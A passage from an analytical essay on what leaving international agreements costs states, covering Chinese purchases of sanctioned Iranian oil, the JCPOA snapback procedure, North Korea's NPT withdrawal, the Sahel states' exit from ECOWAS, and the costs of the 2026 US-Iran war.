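| August 2023 | About $10 below | Sanctions in force, high oil prices |
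| April 2026 | Above Brent | A temporary US waiver for Iranian oil at sea |
| June 2026 | $1–2 below; traders expected up to $2 above | Traders expected another waiver |
| July 2026 | $2–3 below | Some Gulf crude sold at $7–8 below |

The 2023 figure is from MNI's *China's buying of Iranian oil at decade high*. The April figure is from Gardner's *US sanctions Chinese "teapot" refinery for buying billions of dollars*, which explained that the waiver had raised expectations of Indian purchases. The other two are from S&P Global. The refineries had to pay more when other buyers might return, so they have good reason to favor American sanctions on those buyers. They are not especially loyal to Iran either. S&P Global's *China's independent refiners turn to Middle East crude as discounts widen* (2026) reported that they turned to Gulf oil when it became cheaper, and their Iranian imports fell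 to a 17-month low in June.

Besides the discount, Iran has to accept yuan that it can spend mainly in China. It has escaped dependence on American banks partly by depending on one customer, and without a rival buyer, Iranian officials have little bargaining power with China.

### Why the United States did not stop it

In 2025 the United States began to blacklist teapots, China's small independent refineries. Those it listed had trouble receiving crude and had to sell their fuel under other names. The sanctions also deterred some larger independent refiners. In April 2026 the United States blacklisted a much larger company, the Hengli refinery in Dalian, along with about 40 shipping companies and vessels, and warned banks around the world about dealing with Shandong's refineries.

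China replied on 2 May with its own blocking order, which told everyone in China not to recognize or comply with the sanctions on Hengli and four other refiners. *China orders non-compliance with US sanctions on 5 firms* (Yilmaz, 2026) notes that this was the first use of rules China adopted in 2021. Chinese banks now face the same dilemma as Telekom, because they risk losing access to dollar clearing if they serve the five refiners and breaking Chinese law if they refuse. Macao News' *China shields firms from US sanctions, creating 'compliance squeeze' for banks* mentions reports that the US Treasury had written to at least two Chinese lenders. It's not yet clear how strictly China will enforce the order, but a bank in Beijing probably has more reason to fear its own government than a bank in Frankfurt does.

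Experts on sanctions have long thought that penalising China's banks would do far more than penalising its refineries, but the United States has avoided it. A new round of sanctions in August 2026 covered more than 60 brokers, firms and vessels but none of China's major banks. *China Keeps Iranian Oil Flowing Despite New US Sanctions*, a summary of a New York Times report by the partisan Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News, gives former officials' explanations. Richard Nephew, who worked on Iran sanctions under President Obama, recalled the chaos in world aluminium markets when the United States sanctioned the Russian producer Rusal in 2018, and thought that the disruption from sanctioning a major Chinese bank could spread much further. Daniel Tannebaum, formerly of the Treasury, thought Washington would avoid a confrontation while Beijing had more leverage. A one-year pause in China's restrictions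 on rare earth exports was also about to expire.

China therefore had two protections that Europe lacked. Some of its companies had almost nothing to lose in the United States, largely because of how its oil industry happened to develop. China also had a chokepoint of its own, which made the United States reluctant to act against Chinese companies that had more to lose. Europe had small companies too, but they relied on banks with American business, and European governments did not create a bank without such business.

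The US has continued to add sanctions targets. A law signed in September 2026 extended sanctions on Iran, although its main measure, tariffs of up to 100% on third countries, targets buyers of Russian oil and gas. EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury targets Iranian oil intermediaries with sanctions* (2026) reported another set of designations on 20 November.

The US Navy finally cut the flow of oil. The United States blockaded Iran's ports in April 2026, lifted the blockade in mid-June under a ceasefire, and reimposed it when the ceasefire collapsed in mid-July. The blockade had little effect on China at first because Iran had about 150 million barrels afloat in tankers. That stock fell by more than 100 million barrels by mid-June, very roughly 1.5 million a day, which was about as much as China was buying. By mid-October less than 1 million barrels remained, according to UA.News' *Iran's oil stocks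 in floating storage fall to 866,000 barrels*.

China's imports of Iranian crude averaged about 530,000 barrels a day in July and August, 48% below their pre-war level, according to Kpler figures in The National's *China's Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war* (2026). MarineLink's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran's Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* found no sign that any tanker still broadcasting its position had loaded in the Gulf after 17 September. Tankers that had switched off their signals may have loaded unseen, or Iran may have been filling its storage tanks on land. Still, Iran had kept a large and steady customer through eight years of financial pressure, and it seems to have lost that customer because of a few months of blockade.

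### Whether overuse drives others away from the dollar

According to the overuse argument, each time a state uses its hub as a weapon, others have more reason to build a substitute, until the weapon stops working. If this is right, the United States lost some of its future power by leaving the Iran deal, a loss that could not yet be seen in 2018 and 2019.

Global figures give this only weak support. By the International Monetary Fund's count, the dollar's share of the world's currency reserves fell from about 62% at the end of 2018 to about 58% at the end of 2024. But it had been falling for much longer, from about 71% in 1999, and central banks moved much of the money into currencies such as the Australian and Canadian dollars, whose governments usually support American sanctions. The dollar's share of payments sent over SWIFT was higher at the end of 2024 than in 2018, at nearly half, and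 the yuan's was still under 4%. (SWIFT can count only the payments that go through SWIFT, so money that has left the system doesn't appear in these figures at all.)

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) has grown much faster. It settles payments in yuan without going through American banks, and its yearly total rose from about 26 trillion yuan in 2018 to about 175 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total is around $24 trillion, which New York's main private clearing system handles in less than three weeks. CIPS would probably have grown anyway as China's trade and financial markets did, and many of its foreign users still get their payment instructions over SWIFT. Western sanctions on Russia after 2022 are also a much more obvious cause of the recent growth than anything that happened to Iran.

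At $60 a barrel, China's purchases of Iranian oil in 2025 were worth about $30 billion, less than 2% of what New York's dollar-clearing system handles in a single day. Losing all of that business would barely affect the United States, but it provided most of Iran's oil income, so even a small payment channel was enough to weaken the sanctions' effect on Iran, their main target.

The evidence seems to better support a narrower version of the overuse argument, in which repeated sanctions on the same country push its trade towards firms that have nothing to lose, and those firms get better at hiding it, but the hub survives. In 2026, eight years after the US exit, China's state oil companies were still refusing Iranian crude because of their Western banks, and Chinese threats of punishment had not changed that. European governments had more reason than most to build an alternative, but they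 gave up on theirs before it had a banking licence. In August 2026 the United States extended its secondary sanctions again, and the threat was much the same as in 2018. According to Euronews' *What the new US sanctions on Iran mean for European businesses* (2026), companies anywhere that keep trading with Iran risk losing access to the dollar system.

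## What leaving costs a weak state

The American threat to cut companies off from the dollar worked no matter who had broken the Iran deal. The deal's own penalty, snapback, could restore the old UN sanctions, but only against Iran.

### Why no veto could stop snapback

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* covers the early steps of the procedure, and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) covers the later ones:

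1. A participant takes its complaint through the deal's own dispute process, which lasts up to 35 days unless the participants agree to extend it.
2. A participant that is still dissatisfied may notify the Security Council that it believes another is guilty of "significant non-performance".
3. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
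4. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

The third step cleverly reverses the effect of the veto. A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). Normally Russia, for example, can protect a friendly country by vetoing new sanctions on it. Under snapback the Council votes on keeping the sanctions relief, so a Russian veto would only help to end it. Britain, France or the United States could veto the relief alone, and the sanctions would then return automatically. The Council could still decide otherwise within the 30 days, but only through another resolution that any of the three could veto.

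The United States faced no comparable threat. If Iran had taken a complaint about the American exit through all four steps in 2018, as the text allowed, the Security Council would have voted on whether to continue Iran's sanctions relief. The United States could have vetoed the continuation, and Iran would have been under UN sanctions again because it had complained about another state's breach.

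Iran's other remedy was to stop keeping its own promises. The deal recorded Iran's statement that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds for doing so. But any remaining participant could then call this non-performance and start the snapback process.

Power is only part of the explanation. The Security Council had been sanctioning Iran, and the negotiators wanted to be able to restore the sanctions quickly if Iran cheated. They could hardly have included UN sanctions against the United States, which would have vetoed the resolution. But they could have included some other penalty for an American exit, such as money held abroad for Iran to collect, and they did not.

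### The United States tries snapback in 2020

The UN's restrictions on selling major weapons to Iran were due to end on 18 October 2020. On 14 August the United States asked the Security Council to extend them indefinitely. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Russia and China voted against, and the other 11 members, including Britain, France and Germany, abstained.

Six days later Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, notified the Council of Iran's non-performance and claimed the right to snapback. The resolution's text gave his legal argument some support, since paragraph 10 lists the United States by name among the "JCPOA participants" and no provision removes a participant that leaves. But President Trump had announced in the title of a 2018 memorandum that the United States was "ceasing" its participation. Thirteen of the other 14 members rejected the claim, and Indonesia, which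 held the presidency that month, declined to act on it. John Bolton, who had been Trump's national security adviser when the United States left, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the claim's critics were right.

In September 2020 Washington declared that sanctions on Iran were back in force, but almost every other government ignored the declaration. The weapons restrictions expired in October, and in February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the claim that sanctions had been restored. The day after the US exit, Blanc and Walker had noted that some people already thought the United States had lost the right to snapback, though Blanc and Walker themselves considered the question open.

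When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, it gave up the power to restore binding UN sanctions and got nothing in return. This was a real exit cost, because a participant needed only to believe that Iran was in serious breach to restore the sanctions, whatever Russia, China or the Europeans thought.

It is less clear how much the snapback power was worth. UN sanctions need other governments to enforce them, and many would have resented a snapback while Iran was keeping its promises. The United States also found a substitute in September 2020, when Trump authorised secondary sanctions on anyone who traded major weapons with Iran. These did some of what the UN restrictions had done, without needing the Council's votes. After leaving, the United States depended on its European allies to trigger a snapback, which they did in 2025.

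### The E3 use it in 2025

The E3 began the complaint procedure on 14 January 2020, after Iran started to exceed the nuclear limits. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that the E3 extended the talks indefinitely three weeks later. They could do this because, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, no participant had to take a dispute on to the Security Council.

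The E3 returned to snapback because it would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, and they had to give notice about a month before that. They did so on 28 August. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides could not agree on terms.

On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the return of the sanctions by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent it.

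A year later, the E3 and the United States had to use the ordinary procedure. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains that any new sanctions would again need nine votes and no veto. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the effort "an exercise in futility".

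So Iran's breaches exposed it to a penalty that the United States had never faced for its own breaches. The economic damage from snapback was probably modest. *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, published by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, argues that UN sanctions were never the main source of Iran's isolation after 2006, because American sanctions reached much further. By 2025 the American sanctions had been back for seven years. Iran disputes the legal basis for the return of the UN sanctions, as do Russia and China, which are among its most important suppliers and customers.

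This case is weak evidence about exit, though, because Iran never declared that it was leaving the JCPOA. It openly reduced its compliance and claimed the deal gave it the right to do so.

### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article X lets a member leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, after three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It claimed that only one day of notice remained, because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. The other members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

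Most of North Korea's immediate losses came before it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it had frozen its plutonium production in return for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two power reactors. In October 2002 American officials accused it of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the oil stopped in December. If a tonne cost $150, the lost oil was worth about $75 million a year. Work on the reactors stopped at the end of 2003 and never resumed. These losses look like punishment for the suspected enrichment, and they would probably have followed even if North Korea had stayed in the treaty.

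The exit itself brought no UN sanctions. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, and the Council discussed the matter in April and did nothing, largely because China opposed any action. China then hosted the "six-party" talks on North Korea's nuclear programme and kept supplying most of its oil. Its recorded trade with North Korea rose from about $0.7 billion in 2002 to about $1.7 billion in 2006. South Korea's trade with the North roughly doubled over the same years. (Trade isn't a gift, and North Korea had to pay for at least part of what it bought, but a country with growing trade with both its main neighbours is not paying much for leaving a treaty.)

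The United States used its financial chokepoint against North Korea before the UN Security Council acted. In September 2005 the Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern. The bank froze about $25 million of North Korean money, and other banks began turning away North Korean customers. But the Treasury's complaint was about counterfeiting and money laundering.

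The UN imposed sanctions on North Korea's trade in major weapons and luxury goods on 14 October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test and 45 months after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China voted for the sanctions but did little to enforce them, and its trade with North Korea passed $6 billion in 2013.

The heavy losses came only after the nuclear and missile tests of 2016 and 2017, when the Council banned North Korea's main exports, including coal, iron, textiles and seafood, and China mostly complied. China's recorded imports from North Korea fell from about $2.6 billion in 2016 to about $0.2 billion in 2018, though smuggling replaced some of the lost trade. China had limited North Korea's losses in 2003, but its compliance with the bans 14 years later did serious damage because North Korea had almost nowhere else to sell.

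If North Korea had left in 2003 and never tested a weapon, I see little reason to think that China would have agreed to ban its coal exports. Still, the sanctions of 2006 and 2017 may partly have been a delayed penalty for leaving. North Korea left in order to build weapons without inspectors, so the exit and the tests can be seen as one policy.

### Iran's threats to follow

For years, Iran has threatened to leave the NPT. In January 2020 its foreign minister said it would leave if the Europeans took it to the Security Council. The Europeans did so in 2025, but Iran stayed in the treaty.

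Pressure in Iran to leave the NPT grew after the IAEA board's vote of September 2026. Within weeks a member of parliament announced that a withdrawal bill was awaiting the speaker's approval, according to Mehr News Agency's *NPT withdrawal bill submitted to parliament presiding board*. He argued that membership now brought Iran nothing but harm. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* quoted another member as saying on 4 October that the question was on parliament's agenda. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called for a debate on leaving. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense argument in Iranian society and its "power circles", even though the US midterm elections seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for now.

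Iran's government has kept the decision on leaving the NPT away from parliament. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that it would depend on Washington's behavior, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). The chairman of parliament's national security committee promised to pass a law quickly once the state had decided, as Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reported. In late November the foreign ministry's spokesman still denied that Iran had decided to leave, according to Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Iran's ambassador to Pakistan also denied it but acknowledged growing public pressure to leave, according to Tehran Times' *Iran-US message exchanges continue through Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*.

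On paper, Iran has little left to lose by leaving. It is already under American and UN sanctions, and Israel and the United States have already bombed its nuclear sites. Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025, so it would not lose much secrecy either.

Iran probably stays for other reasons. Russia and China voted against the IAEA's referral, and they can defend a member in a dispute over inspections more easily than a state that has renounced the treaty. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that the Kremlin does not want Iran to leave. The three months' notice would also give the United States and Israel a reason to strike again and time to prepare. Once Iran left, it could no longer use the threat of leaving.

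A group of pro-government university lecturers has drafted a law to make Iran's threat to leave the NPT more credible. According to ABNA's *اگر NPT جاسوسی کا ذریعہ بنے تو اس کی رکنیت پر نظرثانی*, the law would withdraw Iran automatically, without a vote in parliament, if anyone attacked its nuclear sites. The lecturers argue that parliament has trouble meeting after an attack and that the rule would deter one. It would deter only an attacker that wanted Iran in the treaty more than it wanted the sites destroyed, and the attackers of 2025 and 2026 risked Iran's withdrawal with little apparent hesitation.

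### Three Sahel states leave ECOWAS

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger are poor, landlocked and dependent on their neighbours' ports, so leaving a regional agreement should do them serious harm. Soldiers took power in all three between 2020 and 2023. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which then had 15 members, suspended them and imposed heavy sanctions on Mali in 2022 and Niger in 2023. The sanctions closed borders and froze state money at the regional central bank. Nigeria also stopped selling electricity to Niger, cutting off most of its supply, and ECOWAS threatened to invade Niger to restore its elected president.

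The three governments announced on 28 January 2024 that they were leaving immediately. ECOWAS held them to the one-year notice period in its treaty, so the exit took effect on 29 January 2025. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe the withdrawal as an attempt to save face after the suspensions. The three governments have formed their own group, the Alliance of Sahel States.

The worst penalties came before the exit, as punishment for the coups. Four weeks after the three states announced they were leaving, ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger, partly in the hope of persuading them to stay. They left anyway, and ECOWAS asked its members to keep accepting passports from the three states and trading with them on the old terms for the time being. If anything, announcing the exit made these states better off than they had been a month earlier.

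Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have had some losses from leaving ECOWAS. The head of the ECOWAS commission warned in February 2024 that projects worth more than $500 million in the three countries could stop. They gave up their votes in the bloc and their claim on its help, and they now trade with Nigeria and Ghana on terms that ECOWAS could withdraw. In 2025 they put a 0.5% levy on imports from outside their alliance, which raises the cost of goods from Nigeria. No good estimate of the total loss seems to exist, and one would be hard to make because all three are also fighting jihadist insurgencies that do far more damage to their economies.

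The three states' main protection was their continued membership in the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose eight members share a currency, a customs union and free movement. The other members include Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo and Benin, whose ports the three landlocked states rely on. This fits the earlier finding that states lose less by leaving one agreement when others overlap with it. A Malian trader can still send cotton to Abidjan and get paid in the same currency. If the three had also left the monetary union, they would have needed a new currency and probably new customs arrangements at every port, and so far they have not taken that risk.

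### Because they are weak, or because of what they did

| Case | What brought the main penalty | When it came | Who limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States leaves the Iran deal, 2018 | The exit, which cost it snapback | August 2020 | The E3 still had the right |
| Iran exceeds the deal's limits from 2019 | Its nuclear work | September 2025 | Russia and China, by refusing to recognise it |
| North Korea leaves the NPT, 2003 | Its nuclear tests | October 2006, and more heavily in 2016–17 | China, until 2016–17 |
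| Sahel states leave ECOWAS, 2025 | The coups | Before the exit | ECOWAS, by lifting sanctions |

The main penalty did not come from a declared departure in any of the three cases involving weaker states. This is evidence against the simple rule that dependent states suffer heavy penalties whenever they leave.

Weakness may still matter. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the Security Council condemned the tests but imposed no sanctions. The United States imposed sanctions but lifted most of them within a little over three years. If conduct were all that mattered, North Korea should have been treated as leniently after its 2006 test. One difference is that India and Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so their tests broke no promise, while North Korea had joined, taken what help it could get and left. Another is that the United States wanted something from both countries,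 especially from Pakistan after September 2001. Pakistan was hardly a strong state, since it was close to default in 1998.

I think a better rule is that a dependent state's expected loss from leaving is roughly the damage that the state controlling its chokepoint could do, multiplied by the chance that it would do it. Suppose one country would lose 20% of its output if its main partner cut it off, but there is only a 5% chance that the partner would do so. The country's expected loss is 1% of output. A second country would lose only 5%, but its partner is hostile and 50% likely to act, so its expected loss is 2.5%, even though it is less dependent than the first.

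In 2003 China could have ruined North Korea but preferred not to. Bad conduct by a weak state makes its partner more likely to act. Such conduct had a large effect on North Korea because China could take so much away. It had almost none on the United States in 2018, because no other participant could do it comparable damage without suffering more harm than it was willing to accept. On this account, a state's weakness determines how much it can lose, and its behaviour helps determine whether it does. This also explains why a weak state cares so much about having one friend with a veto or a shared border.

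### What so few cases can show

These cases show that weak states don't always suffer heavily and at once for leaving. North Korea didn't for almost four years, and the Sahel states haven't so far. But the cases can't show how often weak states do suffer this way. If half of all weak states that left suffered heavily straight away, two picked at random would both avoid it about a quarter of the time. None of these cases is among the withdrawals that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted, which cover only formal organizations and end in 2022.

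These cases are also unusual. The North Korean, Iranian and Sahelian governments were all under sanctions or at odds with their neighbours before they left or threatened to leave, so they had less to lose than an ordinary small trading state. They also had protectors, China for North Korea and increasingly Russia for the others. A better test would include dependent governments on good terms with their partners that wanted to leave an agreement but decided the consequences would be too severe. If exit costs are high for weak states, most of those that want to leave will decide against it, and they will be hard to find because a government that drops the idea early has little reason to disclose it.

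## Whether the 2026 Iran war is a cost of the 2018 exit

Iran depended on banks and oil buyers that the United States could scare away, but it also lies beside the Strait of Hormuz, which America's Gulf allies need to sell most of their oil. Iran left the strait open through eight years of renewed sanctions, then closed it within days of the American and Israeli attack that began the war on 28 February 2026. By November the war had cost American households and taxpayers roughly $280 billion, more than a hundred times what Boeing and the US Treasury had lost through the exit up to then.

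The 2018 exit from the nuclear deal probably made the 2026 war more likely, but nobody can say by how much. Leaving was very expensive for the United States if it caused the war, but almost as cheap as it looked in early 2019 if the war would have happened anyway. Plausible guesses put the American loss anywhere from about $14 billion to more than $100 billion.

### Iran's nuclear steps after 2018

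Iran kept to the deal's limits for a year after the United States left. On 8 May 2019, a few days after the last American oil waivers expired, Iran said it would abandon the limits in stages unless the remaining parties restored its oil sales and banking links. They didn't, and Iran went ahead.

| Date | What Iran did | What the deal allowed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Held more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and enriched to about 4.5% | 300 kg, at up to 3.67% |
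| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment there for 15 years |
| January 2020 | Dropped all limits on centrifuge numbers | 5,060 for enrichment |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% | 3.67% |
| February 2021 | Ended the extra access that inspectors had under the deal | Short-notice visits and continuous monitoring |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% | 3.67% |
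| May 2025 | Held more than 400 kg at 60% | None |

Enriching to 60% was the most serious of these steps. The useful isotope makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, so a plant must process a great deal of material to reach even 5%, and much less for each step after that. Uranium at 60% has already had well over nine tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach 90%, the usual grade for a weapon. The IAEA treats about 42 kg at 60% as enough for one weapon if enriched further, so by that measure Iran's stock in May 2025 was enough for nine or ten.

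Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough material for one nuclear weapon. The Algemeiner's *The JCPOA’s Sunset Has Arrived* (2026), a commentary critical of the deal, accepts that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from about two months to about a year, and that the exit sped up the advances it was meant to prevent. By early 2025 breakout time was down to weeks, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Under Fire As Iran Talks Suggest Return To Pre-2018 Deal*, though Iran would still have had to build the weapon itself. When breakout takes weeks rather than a year, other governments have less time to negotiate and impose sanctions, and they have to decide whether to use force earlier and with less information.

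The timing of Iran's steps gives defenders of the exit some support. Iran went furthest in the months around President Biden's arrival, when American pressure was about to ease. Parliament ordered enrichment to 20% after assassins killed Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist in November 2020, and Iran moved to 60% days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. The exit doesn't explain all of these steps, but it does explain why Iran had little sanctions relief left to lose by taking them.

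In *A security dilemma made worse*, a paper for a think tank that wants American forces out of the Middle East, Kelanic (2026) interprets the build-up as bargaining by Iranian leaders who had concluded that they needed a larger programme to trade for a lasting deal. They set up no centrifuges for the final stage of enrichment, from 60% to 90%, and US intelligence concluded in March 2025 that Iran had not decided to build a weapon.

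### The guarantee Iran asked for

Biden wanted to return to the deal, and talks opened in Vienna in April 2021. Iran asked for a guarantee that no future president would leave again. Biden couldn't give one, because a political commitment doesn't bind the next president. A treaty would have needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, where almost every Republican opposed the deal. Even a treaty might not have been enough, since presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate.

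Iran therefore looked for protection that did not depend on American promises. It wanted to store its newer centrifuges inside the country, under inspectors' seals, instead of destroying them. Suppose replacing destroyed machines would take two years and unsealing stored ones would take two months. If the United States left again, Iran could recover its bargaining position in two months. But the United States would get less from the deal, because Iran could also break out sooner. American officials reportedly expected a restored deal to give a breakout time well under a year, partly because Iranian engineers had since learned to run better machines.

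Iran still wanted a deal, but the United States now got weaker limits for the same promise of sanctions relief. Schmidt tried to measure this kind of lost cooperation with treaty ratifications.

Other disputes also hindered the talks. In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia delayed them by demanding protection for its own trade with Iran. Iran wanted the Revolutionary Guards off the American list of terrorist organisations and wanted the IAEA to close an inquiry into old traces of uranium. By that autumn Iran was suppressing mass protests and supplying Russia with drones, and the Biden administration had mostly lost interest. The exit made a second deal harder to reach, but the two sides might still have reached one without these other disputes.

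### From the 2025 strikes to the 2026 war

President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and in the spring he opened talks with Iran through Oman and gave it about two months to agree. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military commanders the next day. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Kelanic reports a Pentagon estimate that the strikes had set the programme back by up to two years. Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites, and the E3 restored UN sanctions in September.

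The exit probably contributed to the strikes of June 2025. Israel justified them by citing how close Iran was to a nuclear weapon, and Iran could not have held 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60% while keeping to the deal. But Israel was also able to attack because it had badly weakened Hezbollah and destroyed many of Iran's air defences in 2024, which had little to do with the deal.

The nuclear programme explains less about the 2026 war. The US director of national intelligence told Congress in March 2026 that Iran had neither rebuilt the damaged sites nor resumed enrichment. Just before the attack, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, announced that Iran was willing to keep no stockpile of nuclear material. Trump justified the attack by citing Iran's nuclear work, but also its missiles, its support for armed groups and its killing of protesters. The 2015 deal had not covered the last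 three.

### How Iran closed the strait

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz by making ship operators afraid to use it. It hit at least 22 merchant ships in the first phase of the war, mostly with drones and missiles, according to Kelanic. Ships were still striking mines there in November. Before the war the strait carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day, a fifth of the world's supply. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates moved some oil by pipeline instead, but Gulf producers still had to cut output by as much as 14.4 million barrels a day.

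A shipowner makes the same calculation that drove Total out of Iran in 2018. Suppose an owner would make $2 million from a voyage with a ship worth $100 million. The voyage is worth the risk only if the chance of losing the ship is below 2%. If higher freight rates raise the profit to $10 million, the threshold is still only 10%, and the crew may refuse to go. So Iran had to hit only a few ships to keep most others away, just as the United States had to punish only a few banks.

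Iran's chokepoint is much less precise than the American one. The US Treasury can cut off a single bank. Iran can choose which ships to attack, but it can't choose who pays a higher oil price, so closing the Strait of Hormuz also hurt China and India, which had been its customers. The closure also gave the United States a reason to blockade Iran's ports. But by March 2026 the war had already begun, and American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, so Iran had much less reason to hold back than in 2018 or 2019.

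Iran still gained a great deal by using the strait as leverage. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum in mid-June. *Was It Worth It?* (Boot 2026), an assessment by a historian at the Council on Foreign Relations who thought the war a mistake, lists the terms. The United States would waive sanctions and later lift them entirely, release frozen funds and provide for a $300 billion reconstruction fund. Iran would let ships through without charge for 60 days and negotiate about its nuclear programme. This was more relief than Iran had received in 2015, when it accepted strict nuclear limits in return. The United States was now offering that relief to reopen a strait that had been open when it left the 2015 deal.

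The memorandum lasted about three weeks. Iran insisted that ships use a route through its waters and attacked some that did not. The United States resumed its air strikes and blockade. Boot (2026), in *Trump’s Iran Deal Has Collapsed, Leaving the U.S. With Few Good Options*, recalled that on 1 March Trump had expected the war to last four to five weeks at most.

### Where the war and the talks stand

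In early December 2026 the war was in its tenth month, with no settlement in sight. Qatar and Pakistan were carrying messages between the two sides, and a Qatari official still hoped for a breakthrough, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The US Navy was escorting tankers through the strait and blockading Iranian ports.

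Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has proposed a two-day exchange. On the first day the United States would carry out what it has already promised, and on the second Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and start talks on a final agreement. Washington has not accepted. In late November Trump told American troops that victory would come "whenever I want it to be" and mentioned a nuclear site he might bomb if the strikes resumed, according to Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*.

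Iran's hold on the strait has weakened somewhat. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart cited figures showing that traffic in the week to 18 November was about 65% below its pre-war level. But some measures of Gulf crude exports were back to normal, according to *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a newsletter that collects press reports. Pipelines and escorted tankers probably account for the difference. Brent crude had fallen to about $87 a barrel, still above its pre-war price of a little over $70. Exports of refined products such as diesel remained low, which helps explain why American fuel prices had stayed high into the autumn.

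### What the war has cost the United States

The Pentagon put its own spending on the war at $48.3 billion as of 13 November, according to *Iran war costs surpass $48.3 billion; Pentagon yet to assess base damage*, an Associated Press report carried by Business Standard. The figure was $37.5 billion in July. The Vanguard USA's *Iran war cost reaches $47.1 billion, CENTCOM estimate shows* (2026) breaks down the mid-October total of $47.1 billion into about $29 billion for replacing munitions, $11.9 billion for operations and $6 billion for lost equipment. The blockade costs about $32.5 million a day, so it would account for about $0.9 billion of the $1.2 billion added in the four weeks to 13 November.

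These totals leave out damage to American bases in eight countries. One attack on the Navy's headquarters in Bahrain did at least $400 million of damage. DeCamp's article for an anti-war site, *Pentagon Estimates the US Has Spent Over $47 Billion on Iran War* (2026), argued that even the munitions and equipment figures were probably too low. Linda Bilmes of Harvard, whom Kelanic cites, expects the full cost to reach $1 trillion once it includes veterans' health care and interest on borrowing. She made that forecast in April, less than six weeks into the war, and much of the total would fall due over decades.

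American households have paid more through fuel prices than the Pentagon has spent. Gasoline rose from $2.98 a gallon before the war to $4.33 in mid-October, and diesel from $3.76 to $6.33, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran war has cost households thousands of dollars* (2026). The consultancy Moody's Analytics estimated then that the war had cost the average household almost $2,000, including $1,100 in energy costs, $540 in higher interest rates and $360 in military spending. Its later estimate, in HuffPost Greece's *Moody's Analytics*, was $2,147. For about 131 million households, that comes to $281 billion, which is the source of the $280 billion figure above. This total already includes the military spending.

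Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab (2026) compares actual gasoline and diesel prices with estimated prices without the war. Its estimate of the extra cost passed $100 billion on 7 September. By about 20 November it had reached $162.2 billion, or $1,238 per household, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon's Latest $48.3 Billion Iran War Cost Estimate*. Moody's latest energy figure is almost the same, at $1,227 per household, but it also includes the cost of moving goods.

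Both estimates rest on a guess about what fuel would have cost without the war. In KALW's *Californians paying billions in rising fuel costs from Iran war* (2026), the Berkeley energy economist Lucas Davis pointed out that Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries and the United Arab Emirates' departure from OPEC had also moved prices. He thought the war's share would become harder to identify over time. Much of the extra money went to American oil companies, which made record profits, so the country as a whole lost less than its drivers did.

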